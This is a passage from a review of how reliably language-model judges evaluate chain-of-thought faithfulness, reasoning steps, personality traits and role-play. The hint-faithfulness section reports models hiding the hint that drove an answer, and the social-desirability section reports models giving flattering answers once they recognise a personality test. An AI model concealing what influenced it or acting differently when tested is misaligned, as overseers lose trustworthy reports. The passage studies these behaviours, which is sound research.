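These percentages are probably too favourable to the models. The reviewers were two of the researchers, and they saw each model's explanation along with the passage it objected to. If they couldn't agree, they settled the case by a vote that included the models' own verdicts. Nobody rechecked the cases where both models agreed with the label, so any error shared by the label and both models went uncorrected. However, the reviewers did not simply accept the models' explanations. When GPT-5 Mini was alone in its verdict, they sided with it in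 only 8% of cases on QAGS-C and 30% on SummEval.

Human references for very long texts are hard to produce without a model's help. For *Gavel* (2026), annotators extracted 26 kinds of information from legal case summaries averaging 1,130 words. Starting from scratch took too long, so they corrected a list generated by GPT-5. Annotators can easily miss an item that GPT-5 missed, and a judge that tends to miss the same items would then appear more accurate than it is.

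### Whether a model admits to using a hint

A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Researchers test its faithfulness by planting hints that point to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor favours B, and keeping the cases where the model switches to that answer. The hint presumably caused the switch, so a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint's influence. A classifier, often a language-model judge, then checks whether each one does.

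Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases, drawn from 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 questions from two exam-style benchmarks. The first classifier searches for 38 word patterns, such as "the professor suggested". The second, which Young calls the pipeline, uses the same patterns and sends every reasoning chain that matches none of them to three language models, which take a majority vote. The third is a single judge, Claude Sonnet 4, which decided whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, not merely whether the chain mentioned it.

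| Share of chains classed as faithful (%) | Cases | Word patterns | Pipeline | Sonnet judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 899 | 94.4 | 97.6 | 89.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 769 | 78.4 | 94.7 | 84.9 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 997 | 66.5 | 71.9 | 81.0 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 750 | 93.2 | 96.0 | 75.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,193 | 91.6 | 94.8 | 74.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 554 | 85.5 | 91.2 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1,308 | 97.5 | 98.9 | 68.3 |
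| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 900 | 67.6 | 75.1 | 62.8 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 732 | 37.5 | 67.4 | 60.9 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 580 | 70.9 | 80.2 | 56.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 982 | 55.1 | 66.5 | 56.3 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 612 | 26.5 | 37.1 | 39.7 |
| All models | 10,276 | 74.4 | 82.6 | 69.7 |

With this many cases, random error in the overall rates is less than a percentage point either way, so chance can't explain the differences. Young reports a gap of 2.6 to 30.6 points between the pipeline and the Sonnet judge, depending on the model. When the word patterns are included as well, each model's highest and lowest scores differ by at least 7.7 points.

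The pipeline and the Sonnet judge also rank the 12 models differently. Qwen3.5-27B is the most faithful according to the pipeline but seventh according to the judge, while OLMo-3.1-32B rises from ninth to third. Seed-1.6-Flash comes last in both. The two rankings have a correlation of 0.67, but with only 12 models the plausible range runs from 0.16 to 0.90. Even with a perfect classifier, the comparison between models would not be quite fair, because each model is scored only on the hints that changed its own answers, and some hints are easier to admit to than others.

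The classifiers disagree far more about some hints than others:

| Hint | Pipeline (%) | Sonnet judge (%) | Kappa | Faithful for the pipeline only | Faithful for Sonnet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An authority suggests the answer (sycophancy) | 97.3 | 53.9 | 0.06 | 883 | 2 |
| The model supposedly gave this answer before (consistency) | 68.6 | 35.5 | 0.11 | 267 | 52 |
| The question's metadata contains the answer | 60.4 | 69.9 | 0.36 | 151 | 297 |
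| The grading code reveals the answer | 80.6 | 77.7 | 0.42 | 313 | 230 |
| The answer comes from improper access | 88.4 | 79.4 | 0.35 | 432 | 141 |

*Lie to Me* (2026), a companion study of the same models, shows how the choice of classifier can change a published conclusion. Using the Sonnet judge, Young reports that faithfulness ranges from 39.7% to 89.9% between models and that models are least open about consistency and sycophancy hints. With the pipeline, the range is 37.1% to 98.9%, and sycophancy is the hint that models admit to most often.

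Comparisons with earlier work are even less reliable. Chen, Benton and colleagues reported in 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25% of the time. Young's figures for DeepSeek-R1 are 74.8% and 94.8%, but the prompts and model versions also differed, so the classifier is only one possible reason for the gap. The measured rate also depends on which text is searched. A keyword search in *Lie to Me* found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' thinking but only 28.6% of their answers to the user. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress the acknowledgement, though answers also tend to be shorter than the thinking, leaving less room for it.

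### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

Young attributes the disagreement mainly to different definitions of faithfulness. Suppose a model writes that the professor suggested B, and that after careful analysis it also arrives at B. The word patterns class the chain as faithful because it mentions the hint. The Sonnet judge classes it as unfaithful because the model presents the answer as the product of its own analysis and does not give the hint as a reason.

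The right definition depends on the purpose. A mention may be enough for someone who monitors a model's reasoning for outside influence, because it draws attention to the professor's remark. But the same chain is misleading as an explanation of the answer. The model gave a different answer before it saw the remark, so the remark probably changed its answer, and "I also arrive at B" leaves that out.

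A difference in definition is not judge bias, but the two can occur together. Let *M* be the true share of chains that mention the hint and *R* the true share that present it as a reason. Let *e*ₚ and *e*ₛ be the net errors that the pipeline and the Sonnet judge make by their own definitions. The gap between their scores is then

gap = (*M* − *R*) + (*e*ₚ − *e*ₛ)

Young's experiment measures the whole gap, 12.9 points, but not its parts, because no person labelled any of the cases.

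The direction of the disagreements helps distinguish differences in definition from classifier mistakes. A chain can't present a hint as a reason without referring to it, so a difference in definition should produce cases that only the pipeline classes as faithful and almost none that only the Sonnet judge does. The sycophancy hint fits this pattern closely, with 883 cases classed as faithful only by the pipeline and 2 only by the judge. Across all five hints, however, only the judge classes 722 cases as faithful, 7% of the total. In most of these, one of the classifiers has probably made a mistake.

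In one of Young's examples, a model that had seen the answer in the metadata wrote that D seemed "most consistent with the expected format". The pipeline missed this, while the Sonnet judge counted it as an indirect reference to the metadata. That reading may be generous. The pipeline's three language models are also given only the first 4,000 characters of a model's thinking, so they would miss an admission that came later. People could separate the two components by labelling a few hundred chains under each definition.

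### Judging the steps of an argument

Other researchers call reasoning "faithful" if each step follows from those before it and no essential step is missing. This is separate from whether the reasoning reflects what drove the answer, and it is easier to test, because a researcher can introduce a flaw into a sound argument and check whether a judge detects it.

In *C²-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) took 450 maths solutions in which people had marked every step as correct. They replaced a step near the middle of each with a plausible but illogical version. The judges first assessed that step along with the steps before it, then searched the whole solution for an error. Each judge also did both tasks on the original solutions, to measure how often it raised false alarms.

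| | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step: broken steps flagged | 82.7% | 94.7% | 92.0% |
| Single step: correct steps flagged | 11.4% | 29.6% | 10.4% |
| Single step: difference | 71.3 | 65.1 | 81.6 |
| Whole solution: damaged ones flagged | 89.3% | 88.4% | 94.2% |
| Whole solution: correct ones flagged | 54.9% | 49.3% | 40.4% |
| Whole solution: difference | 34.4 | 39.1 | 53.8 |
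| Whole solution: broken step correctly located | 57.6% | 55.8% | 68.0% |

On single steps, DeepSeek has the highest detection rate but the worst overall performance, because it also flags nearly three in ten correct steps. The detection rate minus the false-alarm rate is Youden's *J*, in percentage points. False alarms make up a larger share of flags when errors are rare. If one step in 20 were broken, about 86% of DeepSeek's flags and about 68% of o4-mini's would be on correct steps.

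Whole solutions are harder to judge. The judges flagged 40% to 55% of the perfect ones, and when they flagged a damaged one, they often pointed to the wrong step, usually one too early in the solution. Checking each step separately would not necessarily help. If errors were independent, o4-mini's false-alarm rate of 10.4% per step would mean that a correct solution of the typical 13 steps passed unflagged only about a quarter of the time.

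Detection also depended on what the judges could verify. The broken steps that o4-mini caught contained more mathematical symbols than those it missed. When it accepted a broken step, it tended to describe the step as a natural continuation instead of checking it against what came before.

The judges found missing steps harder to notice than wrong ones. Mittal and Arike deleted between 10% and 70% of the steps in the middle part of each solution and had the judges rate completeness from 0 to 4. With 70% of those steps gone, the judges' average ratings were between 2.9 and 3.3, compared with a reference of 2.2. The reference scores came from GPT-4.1, which had seen the full solution and the deleted steps, so the size of the overrating is uncertain. The judges were also poor at telling which solutions had lost more. Their rank correlation with the reference never exceeded 0.33, and DeepSeek's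 was about zero when only 10% of the steps were missing.

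## Social desirability in models' answers and judgements

Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that others would approve of. In the 1950s the American psychologist Allen Edwards found that the more desirable people judged a trait to be, the more likely respondents were to claim it. This makes personality questionnaires hard to interpret, because a high score for kindness may come from a kind person or from someone who knows that kindness is admired. In 1960 Douglas Crowne and David Marlowe published a 33-item scale to measure the bias itself. Many of its statements describe admirable but rare conduct, such as never having intensely disliked anyone, so a person who claims many of them is probably describing themselves too favourably.

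A language model can show social desirability bias when it answers a questionnaire about itself, and also when it judges someone else's text and overrates socially approved traits such as warmth. Evidence that a model does one does not show that it does the other. Only the second is a judge bias, but the first also matters for measuring persona fidelity, because some researchers test a role-playing model by having it fill in a personality questionnaire in character.

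### Models that describe themselves

Most of this research uses the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency toward anxiety and low mood). People generally approve of high scores on the first four and a low score on neuroticism.

In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave a 100-item Big Five questionnaire to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They varied the number of questions in each batch from 1 to 20 and started a new session for each batch. The answers became more socially desirable as the batches grew. When the batch size rose from 1 to 20, GPT-4's conscientiousness score rose from 3.25 to 4.20 on a five-point scale and its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02. Its average shift across the five traits was 1.20 human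 standard deviations, which would take a person from the 50th percentile to about the 88th. With batches of 10, the shift was 1.06 for GPT-4, 0.98 for Llama 3, 0.62 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.18 for Llama 2.

Salecha and colleagues think the models answered as they did because they recognised that they were being tested. Given five questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify the source as a personality survey more than 90% of the time, while GPT-3.5 did so 45% of the time. A larger batch also lets a model keep its answers consistent with one another, so the better evidence comes from a condition in which the researchers showed GPT-4 a single question and told it that the question came from a Big Five survey. This had about the same effect as asking five questions at once.

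Another possible cause is acquiescence, a tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. To test for it, Salecha and colleagues reworded every item with a negation, so that agreeing would lower the trait score instead of raising it. GPT-4's shift shrank from 1.22 to 0.54 standard deviations, so acquiescence may explain part of the effect, though they conclude that it doesn't explain all of it. Shuffling or paraphrasing the questions made little difference, which makes it less likely that the models were reciting memorised answers.

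Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, found a much smaller effect with items from the Crowne–Marlowe scale. They compared models' answers in an anonymous setting and a public one, and GPT-4o scored 0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1. But this score measures only the difference between the two settings, so a model that gave equally idealised answers in both would score zero.

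### Choosing between equally flattering statements

On an ordinary rating (Likert) scale, a respondent can agree with every flattering statement. To prevent this, Edwards made people choose between two similarly desirable statements, such as "I finish my chores promptly" and "I make friends easily". Wanting to look good then gives them no reason to prefer either.

The reason this works can be written down. Suppose that a statement's appeal to a respondent is *u*, which depends on the respondent's traits, and that the wish to impress adds *c* times the statement's desirability *s*. On a rating scale the whole of *cs* goes into the answer. In a choice between two statements, the answer depends on the difference in their appeal:

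(*u*₂ + *cs*₂) − (*u*₁ + *cs*₁) = (*u*₂ − *u*₁) + *c*(*s*₂ − *s*₁)

If the two statements are equally desirable, the last term is zero, however much the respondent wants to impress.

Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, built such a questionnaire for language models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the desirability of each statement on a nine-point scale, and an optimisation procedure then paired statements about different traits. The two statements in each of the 30 pairs differed in desirability by 0.03 points on average and by at most 0.18. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then played 50 personas, each with an assigned Big Five profile. Each persona rated the 60 statements one at a time and also rated, on a seven-point scale, which statement in each pair was more accurate and by how much. It did both tasks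 twice, once when instructed to be honest and once when instructed to make the best possible impression.

With the rating scale, the second instruction produced a statistically significant shift in the approved direction for all 45 combinations of model and trait. With the pairs, only 4 of the 45 shifts were significant.

The drawback of paired comparisons is a less accurate profile. A comparison shows which of two traits is stronger in a persona but not how strong either is. If a researcher only counted the choices, a persona high on all five traits could look the same as one low on all five. Okada and colleagues avoided this with a statistical model that estimates the strength of each trait from the whole pattern of comparisons. Most of the resulting estimates still correlated above 0.5 with the assigned profiles, but they usually matched them less closely than the rating-scale estimates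 did. The rating scale had the advantage of 60 answers per persona, compared with 30 for the pairs.

Fewer answers also make scores noisier and shifts harder to detect, so the drop from 45 significant results to 4 may overstate the improvement. Noise doesn't explain the whole drop, however, because the average profiles of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro moved much less with pairs than with ratings. The larger limitation is that the experiment measured how far models can distort a questionnaire when told to fake their answers, which may be more than they do unprompted.

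### Judges that infer personality

There is less evidence on judges. *PACIFIC* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a data set that links people's preferences to the Big Five traits. For example, someone who enjoys concerts only from the standing area near the stage counts as high in extraversion. Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model, inferred traits from 200 such statements, spread evenly over the high and low ends of the five traits. It recognised the high ends well, but its accuracy on the low ends was between 0% and 40%, with 5% for low agreeableness. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to social desirability bias, which they trace to training on human feedback.

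A simpler explanation is that Gemma may have tended to report that a trait was present. Its overall accuracy was 54.5%, and answering "high" every time would have scored 50%. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Reading or Misreading?*, found a bias of this sort when they added psychological and linguistic cues to the prompts of models inferring personality from text.

Neuroticism can help separate the two explanations, because low neuroticism is the socially approved end of the trait. A judge biased towards approved traits should recognise low neuroticism easily, while a judge biased towards answering "present" should miss it. Gemma recognised it only 40% of the time, which fits the second explanation better. The test is imperfect, though, because low neuroticism in *PACIFIC* means accepting risk and discomfort for the sake of efficiency, such as booking a 45-minute layover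 instead of a three-hour one. That is less obviously admirable than being calm.

Two other results from the same data set are also evidence against a general failure to recognise unflattering traits. When Gemma read short answer options instead of users' stated preferences, it recognised low agreeableness 92% of the time. When it was given five of a user's preferences and had to pick the option that the user would like, it was right on 74.5% of the questions about users at the low ends of the traits and 51.5% of those about users at the high ends. Zhao and colleagues argue that the failure to recognise low traits leads to worse recommendations for these users, but Gemma's recommendations were more accurate for them. On the same task, Gemini 2.5 Pro was at least 97.5% accurate at both ends of every trait.

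Other studies of personality judgements give a mixed picture:

- In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025), models placed far too many speakers in the "high" group for agreeableness and conscientiousness, by nearly 300 where the true number was about 100. They were poor judges in any case, since no correlation with the true scores reached 0.30.
- *Exploring a Gamified Personality Assessment Method through Interaction with LLM Agents* (2025) found that six models overestimated conscientiousness and underestimated neuroticism, as a desirability bias would predict. But they also underestimated openness and agreeableness, which it would not.
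- In *Beyond Self-Reports* (2025), models that observed other models rated their agreeableness more than a standard deviation above the subjects' own ratings. The paper takes this as a bias in the self-reports. The observers could equally have been too generous, and comparing the two sets of ratings can't settle which.

In a more controlled experiment, Mahmud, Ullah and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?*, wrote profiles of six fictional employees, two socially attractive, two mixed and two unattractive. Fourteen models and 198 people rated how much they would like each employee's company on a scale from 1 to 7. Both groups put the profiles in nearly the same order, but the models used more extreme scores. They rated the attractive profiles 0.49 points higher than people did and the unattractive ones 0.49 points lower. In a version with the genders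 swapped, the differences were 0.66 and 0.57. The models' gap between attractive and unattractive profiles was 33% wider than people's in the first version and 44% wider in the second. Some of the difference may come from careless human raters, whose answers pull the average towards the middle of the scale.

Here the raters were asked to judge likeability, so responding to it was not an error. The result matters for fidelity only if the same strong reaction affects a score meant to measure something else. The profile of Theo, who has limited emotional warmth and is not always available, suggests how that might look. The models rated him lower than people did and ranked a colleague above him, whereas people preferred Theo.

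### What a bonus for warmth would do to a persona score

An invented example shows how much damage such a leak could do. Suppose a judge is supposed to score persona fidelity but actually computes

score = fidelity + 0.6 × desirability

Let fidelity be 1 for a reply that is in character and 0 otherwise, and let desirability be +1 for a warm reply and −1 for a blunt one.

| | Warm reply | Blunt reply | Lead of the in-character reply |
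|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeable character | 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 | 0 − 0.6 = −0.6 | 2.2 |
| Disagreeable character | 0 + 0.6 = 0.6 | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 | −0.2 |

The true lead is 1 in both rows. The judge more than doubles that lead for the agreeable character, but scores the out-of-character reply higher for the disagreeable one. In general, a weight of *w* on desirability turns a true lead of *g* into *g* + 2*w* for agreeable characters and *g* − 2*w* for disagreeable ones, so the wrong reply wins for a disagreeable character whenever *w* is more than half of *g*. The weight probably varies from judge to judge, as attribute weights generally do.

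Testing equal numbers of agreeable and disagreeable characters doesn't solve the problem. The average lead in the table is (2.2 − 0.2) / 2 = 1, exactly the true value, although the judge is wrong about every disagreeable character. The effect on a ranking is worse. A model that always stays in character would score 1.6 for agreeable characters and 0.4 for disagreeable ones, an average of 1.0. A model that ignored its instructions and was warm to everyone would score 1.6 and 0.6, an average of 1.1, so it would rank first with half the fidelity.

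### The missing direct test

Measuring how much weight a judge gives to desirability would require varying how desirable a reply is while keeping its fidelity fixed. No published study appears to have done this. *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, but it does roughly the reverse, keeping the reply fixed and varying its fidelity. In one of its benchmarks, a judge scores the same reply against the correct personality profile and against the opposite one, such as high and low agreeableness, and passes if it gives the higher score for the correct profile.

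GPT-5.4 passed 97.0% of the time, Gemini 3 Flash 94.9%, DeepSeek-V3.2 81.0% and Llama 3.1 55.2%. Most of the failures were ties, where the model gave both profiles equal scores. Li and colleagues also report a measure that gives half credit for a tie. Combining the two measures shows that GPT-5.4 tied in the remaining 3% of cases and never preferred the wrong profile. Llama tied in about 31% of cases and preferred the wrong profile in about 14%.

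These results show that the best judges can tell a profile from its opposite. They don't rule out a bonus for warmth, because the two scores being compared are for the same reply and the bonus affects both equally. The judge in the invented example scores the warm reply 1.6 against the agreeable profile and 0.6 against the disagreeable one, and the blunt reply −0.6 and 0.4. It would pass every time, because the correct profile always gets the higher score.

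The bonus appears only when the replies are compared. Averaged over the two profiles, the warm reply scores 1.1 and the blunt one −0.1, and the difference of 1.2 is twice the weight of 0.6. A real experiment could score both replies against both profiles in the same way, but it would also need people to confirm that the warm reply suits the agreeable character as well as the blunt one suits the disagreeable character. Otherwise, a difference in how well the replies portray their characters would look like a bias.

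### Possible causes

The usual explanation is training on human approval. Developers tune chatbots towards responses that people rate highly, and people tend to like politeness and warmth, so a tuned model may treat these as signs of quality. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) offers a related explanation, safety training, for why models struggle to play deceitful and manipulative characters. Nobody has isolated the effect of approval training on judges' scores, although *Exploring a Gamified Personality Assessment Method through Interaction with LLM Agents* proposes doing so by comparing tuned models with their untuned versions. Approval training can't be the only influence on the questionnaire results. Meta had tuned both Llama 2 and Llama 3 on human preferences, yet one shifted by 0.18 standard deviations and the other by 0.98.

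Training data may also cause the bias. Models learn from text by people who present themselves favourably, and from many discussions of the Big Five, including which scores are good to have. Salecha and colleagues expect the bias to appear on other questionnaires that are equally common in training data, and perhaps not on obscure ones. Learning from such text would explain why a model gives favourable answers about itself on a familiar test, but it is less clear that it would make the same model overrate warmth in a stranger's reply.

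A judge may also favour socially approved traits because they often accompany quality. If most people in a population are agreeable, guessing "agreeable" when the evidence is weak is sensible, but this doesn't justify assigning 400 people to a group that has only 100 members. In customer service, a warm reply is usually better than a curt one with the same content. A judge that has learned this will agree with human raters on most ordinary tasks, but it will go wrong when the reply is supposed to come from someone curt.

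## Judging personas and role-play

A character can reply to a message in many ways without stepping out of character, whereas a factual question usually has one right answer. In one test item from Li and colleagues, a model plays Pinocchio, whose profile describes him as innocent, naive and adventurous. The user says they have seen a deer and some birds, but no talking cricket. In one candidate reply, he observes that watching wildlife can be a serene experience, which gets nothing wrong about Pinocchio but doesn't sound like a naive puppet. In the reply marked correct, he says that deer and birds are magical in their own way. Another reply is marked wrong, though many readers would find it just as innocent. In it, he exclaims that a deer is pretty amazing and that the user may meet a talking cricket someday.

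Checking claims against a source, as a judge does with a summary, would therefore miss the most important failures. When several replies are good, a judge and a person can also disagree without either being wrong. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) reports a kappa between a judge and a human annotator of 0.44 on role-specific instructions and 0.12 on general instructions, and attributes the lower figure to cases where several responses were equally acceptable. Each figure is based on 50 items and one annotator, who was also one of the researchers.

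Other studies report closer agreement. In *From Facts to Insights* (2026), GPT-5.1's scores for role-play correlated at 0.82 and 0.84 with those of two annotators, whose scores correlated with each other at 0.88. The paper also reports agreement above 99% between GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, but this figure seems to compare average scores, which can match even if the judges score individual replies differently.

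### Recognising who is speaking

In *PersonaEval*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that a judge can't assess how well someone plays a character unless it can tell who is speaking. Their benchmark shows a judge two consecutive turns of dialogue and names only the first speaker. The judge divides its confidence among four candidates for the second speaker, each with a written profile. To make the wrong candidates plausible, the researchers had each of three text-similarity models pick the profile most like the correct one.

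The benchmark has 28,565 cases. Of these, 26,208 come from English novels and 1,658 from Chinese screenplays. The other 699 come from videos in which an expert explains a subject to people at five levels, from a child to a fellow expert. In these cases, the judge has to identify the level.

| Judge | Correct first choice (%) | Correct answer in top two (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.8 | 92.6 |
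| DeepSeek-R1 | 64.8 | 90.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.0 | 91.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.2 | 91.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 54.0 | 83.8 |
| o3-mini | 41.7 | 76.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen2.5-32B | 41.4 | 75.0 |
| GPT-4o | 40.9 | 83.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 37.7 | 77.7 |

Twenty students averaged 90.8% on a sample of 50 cases.

The two best judges are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. QwQ-32B, which was trained to reason with reinforcement learning, also did much better than Qwen2.5-32B, a non-reasoning model of the same size. But o3-mini is a reasoning model and did worse than GPT-4.1, so reasoning doesn't make up for other weaknesses.

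Training a model to play characters did not help it recognise them. Two Doubao models that ByteDance had fine-tuned for role-play did worse than the general models they came from, and a Llama model fine-tuned on dialogue from novels couldn't produce usable answers. Showing a judge up to five solved examples helped somewhat. Majority voting over repeated runs made almost no difference, which suggests the errors were systematic.

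In one case that Zhou and colleagues consider easy, a model must identify who tells Harry Potter that he is getting obsessed with Malfoy. The answer is Ron, since Harry thinks to himself that Ron doesn't understand how important something is. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave Hermione 75% and Ron 10% because the measured tone sounded more like her. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models rely on style where people work out who is talking to whom. But a judge of persona fidelity should notice style too, and this case mostly tests whether the judge can follow a conversation.

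### How far the PersonaEval scores carry over

The benchmark deliberately leaves out easy cases. Zhou and colleagues started with more than 110,000 cases, dropped very short replies, and then dropped every case in which the model Qwen-max gave the right candidate more than 50% confidence. About a quarter remained. If Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the speaker in 95% of the excluded cases, its accuracy on the full pool would be about 88%. The filter also puts models that resemble Qwen-max at a disadvantage, so it may exaggerate QwQ's lead over Qwen2.5-32B. The researchers acknowledge the possible bias and recommend filtering with several different models.

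The human score comes from a different selection, made up of 50 cases that DeepSeek-R1 had answered confidently and wrongly, so R1 would have scored zero. Zhou and colleagues argue that this makes the comparison conservative, because people did well even where a strong model failed. However, a case that a model gets wrong isn't necessarily hard for a person, and nobody measured how people would do on the full benchmark. On the three Chinese cases in the sample, the students averaged only 60%, although they could use translation tools. People are not always better judges than models. *Stranger, Fan, or Peer?* (2026) used a fine-tuned judge to match a speaker's lines to one of three biographies, because earlier studies had found people poor at this kind of task.

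Some of the cases also look faulty. Choosing the most similar profiles as wrong answers makes it likely that a character will appear twice under different names. One published example offers both "Huck Finn" and "Huckleberry Finn", and another offers both "Tywin Lannister" and "Lord Tywin Lannister". The second example also marks Tywin as correct, although its explanation gives the speaker as Tyrion. If the right character appears twice, even a perfect judge has to guess between the two names. The paper doesn't report how often characters are duplicated. The human sample probably contains few such cases, since a judge that sees two names for the same character will rarely be confident in either.

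In most role-play evaluations, the prompt tells the judge which character is speaking. It is easier to notice that Ron sounds like a customer-service agent than to tell from a single line whether Ron or Hermione is speaking. A judge could also identify a character from a plot detail and still be poor at assessing tone. PersonaEval therefore measures a skill related to scoring personas, but its error rates are not the error rates of persona scores.

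The newest models tested date from mid-2025, and no scores for 2026 models appear to have been published. The versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in the table are only eight months apart and scored 40.9% and 58.2%, so current models would probably score well above 68.8%.

Famous characters also make acting harder to measure. *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation* (2026) found that models scored lower on an existing role-play benchmark when the researchers hid the characters' names. Part of a high score may therefore reflect what a model learned about a famous character in training rather than how well it can follow a profile.

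### Scoring persona fidelity in parts

Most judges of role-play give a single score for the whole reply. PRISM, the method that Li and colleagues propose, asks about three dimensions separately: what the reply is trying to do (task framing), how it treats the other person (interpersonal stance) and how it is worded (linguistic style). For each dimension, the judge chooses between three descriptions, A, B and C. If the character is highly agreeable, the descriptions for stance are roughly:

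- A: warm and accommodating
- B: mixed, generic or hard to tell
- C: blunt and less accommodating

A is always the description that fits the character, although the prompt shows the three in random order. PRISM doesn't use the judge's written answer. It takes the probability that the model assigns to each label and rescales the three so that they add up to 1:

*q*(A) = *p*(A) / (*p*(A) + *p*(B) + *p*(C))

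If the model gives A a probability of 0.60, B 0.20 and C 0.10, with the remaining 0.10 spread over other continuations, *q*(A) is 0.60 / 0.90, or 0.67. The final score is the average of *q*(A) over the three dimensions. If *q*(A) were 0.40 for task framing and 0.90 for style, this reply would score 0.66.

The method may also be less prone to favoring warm replies, because the judge describes a reply instead of grading it. For a disagreeable character, "blunt" is the matching description. Li and colleagues did not test this. PRISM needs access to the model's probabilities, so they ran it only on open models.

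Each group in their hard benchmark has one correct match between a profile and a reply, and two mismatches. Strict accuracy is the share of groups in which the correct match scores higher than both mismatches. The other two measures compare the score of one match with the score of one mismatch at a time, and give half credit for a tie. One makes these comparisons within each group, and the other makes them across the whole benchmark.

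| Hard benchmark (%) | Strict accuracy | Pairs within a group | Pairs across the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, direct score | 44.6 | 78.9 | 78.0 |
| Qwen2.5, direct score | 36.5 | 71.7 | 68.6 |
| Qwen2.5, PRISM | 68.2 | 80.9 | 76.0 |
| Llama 3.1, direct score | 3.9 | 58.3 | 58.2 |
| Llama 3.1, PRISM | 60.3 | 75.9 | 67.0 |
| Human raters, 50 groups | 75.0 | 90.5 | 87.8 |

An older open model with PRISM beats GPT-5.4 by 23.6 points on strict accuracy, but by only 2 points on pairs within a group. GPT-5.4 is ahead across the benchmark.

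### How much of the gain comes from breaking ties

The direct judges gave whole-number scores from 1 to 5, so they often gave two replies the same score. Strict accuracy counts a tie as a failure. PRISM's scores are fractions, which almost never tie.

The table shows how much ties lower GPT-5.4's strict accuracy. If GPT-5.4 never gave ties and still got 78.9% of the pairs right, it would get 21.1% wrong. Each group contains two pairs, so at most 42.2% of groups could contain an error, and strict accuracy would be at least 57.8%. The actual figure is 44.6%, so the shortfall must come from ties. Adding a tiny random number to every score would break the ties and, on average, bring GPT-5.4 to 57.8% or higher. This would remove more than half of PRISM's 23.6-point lead without improving GPT-5.4's judgement.

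PRISM helps the small models beyond breaking ties, since Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 also improve when ties get half credit. Whether the three dimensions are responsible is less clear. On the hard benchmark, Llama got about 76% of pairs right using linguistic style alone, the same as with all three dimensions. On Pinocchio-type items, style alone did slightly better than the average of all three. For Qwen, averaging the three dimensions added about 2 points over the best single dimension on the hard benchmark.

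A useful control would keep the single overall question and average the scores from 1 to 5, weighting each by the probability the model assigns to it. This would give a fine-grained score without dividing persona fidelity into parts. Li and colleagues do not report this comparison.

GPT-5.4's lead across the whole benchmark also matters in practice. Ranking role-playing models means averaging scores from many different scenes, so a score of 0.7 should mean about the same in each.

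### Are the mismatches really out of character?

The researchers made the mismatches in the hard benchmark by swapping traits. In one group, a friend congratulates a writer called Eesha on finishing her book. Her profile gives her high agreeableness, and in the correct reply she is overwhelmed with gratitude and praises the friend's kindness. The first mismatch pairs this profile with a reply written for a highly extraverted Eesha, who thanks the friend warmly and offers to take him out for dinner and drinks. The second keeps the grateful reply but changes the profile to high neuroticism.

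Neither looks like a clear violation. A person can be both agreeable and extraverted, and an anxious person can be overwhelmed with gratitude. The judge is told to check whether a reply is consistent with the profile, so giving both replies a 5 may be correct. Some of the ties that lower GPT-5.4's score could therefore be right.

There is some evidence, however, that the typical mismatch does look out of character to human raters. Three graduate students rated 50 groups from the hard benchmark and gave the correct matches an average of 4.21 out of 5, compared with 2.24 for the mismatches. But they agreed only moderately (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.57), and their strict accuracy was 75%. A judge that scored much higher than that would probably have learned how the benchmark was built.

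PRISM rewards replies that visibly express a trait, but a reply can be consistent with a trait without expressing it. A reply that gives the time of a meeting is consistent with almost any character, but PRISM would probably label it as hard to tell and give it a low score. A model trained on such scores could learn to exaggerate traits, for example by making an agreeable character excessively warm in every line.

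### Judges that prefer a disclaimer

A judge can recognise that a reply is in character and still rate it lower for that. Cao and colleagues used pairs of replies to separate what judges detect from what they prefer. In one example, a user greets Obi-Wan Kenobi, the Jedi from *Star Wars*. One reply confirms that he is Obi-Wan and asks what brings the user to this planet. The other apologises, explains that it is an artificial intelligence called "Obi" and offers to help.

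Twelve of the 21 judges preferred the disclaimer, whereas six of seven human raters preferred the role-play and one abstained. The disagreement was about which attribute should decide the verdict, since the judges had understood the replies. Eighteen found the role-play more creative and more interesting, and 17 found the disclaimer more open about its limitations. In each case, the remaining judges gave no stable answer.

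Size doesn't explain the split. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the disclaimer, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the role-play. All three Gemma models chose the role-play, and both Llama 4 models chose the disclaimer. Among the Qwen3.5 models, the four smallest and the 122-billion-parameter model chose the disclaimer, while the 27-billion and 397-billion-parameter models chose the role-play.

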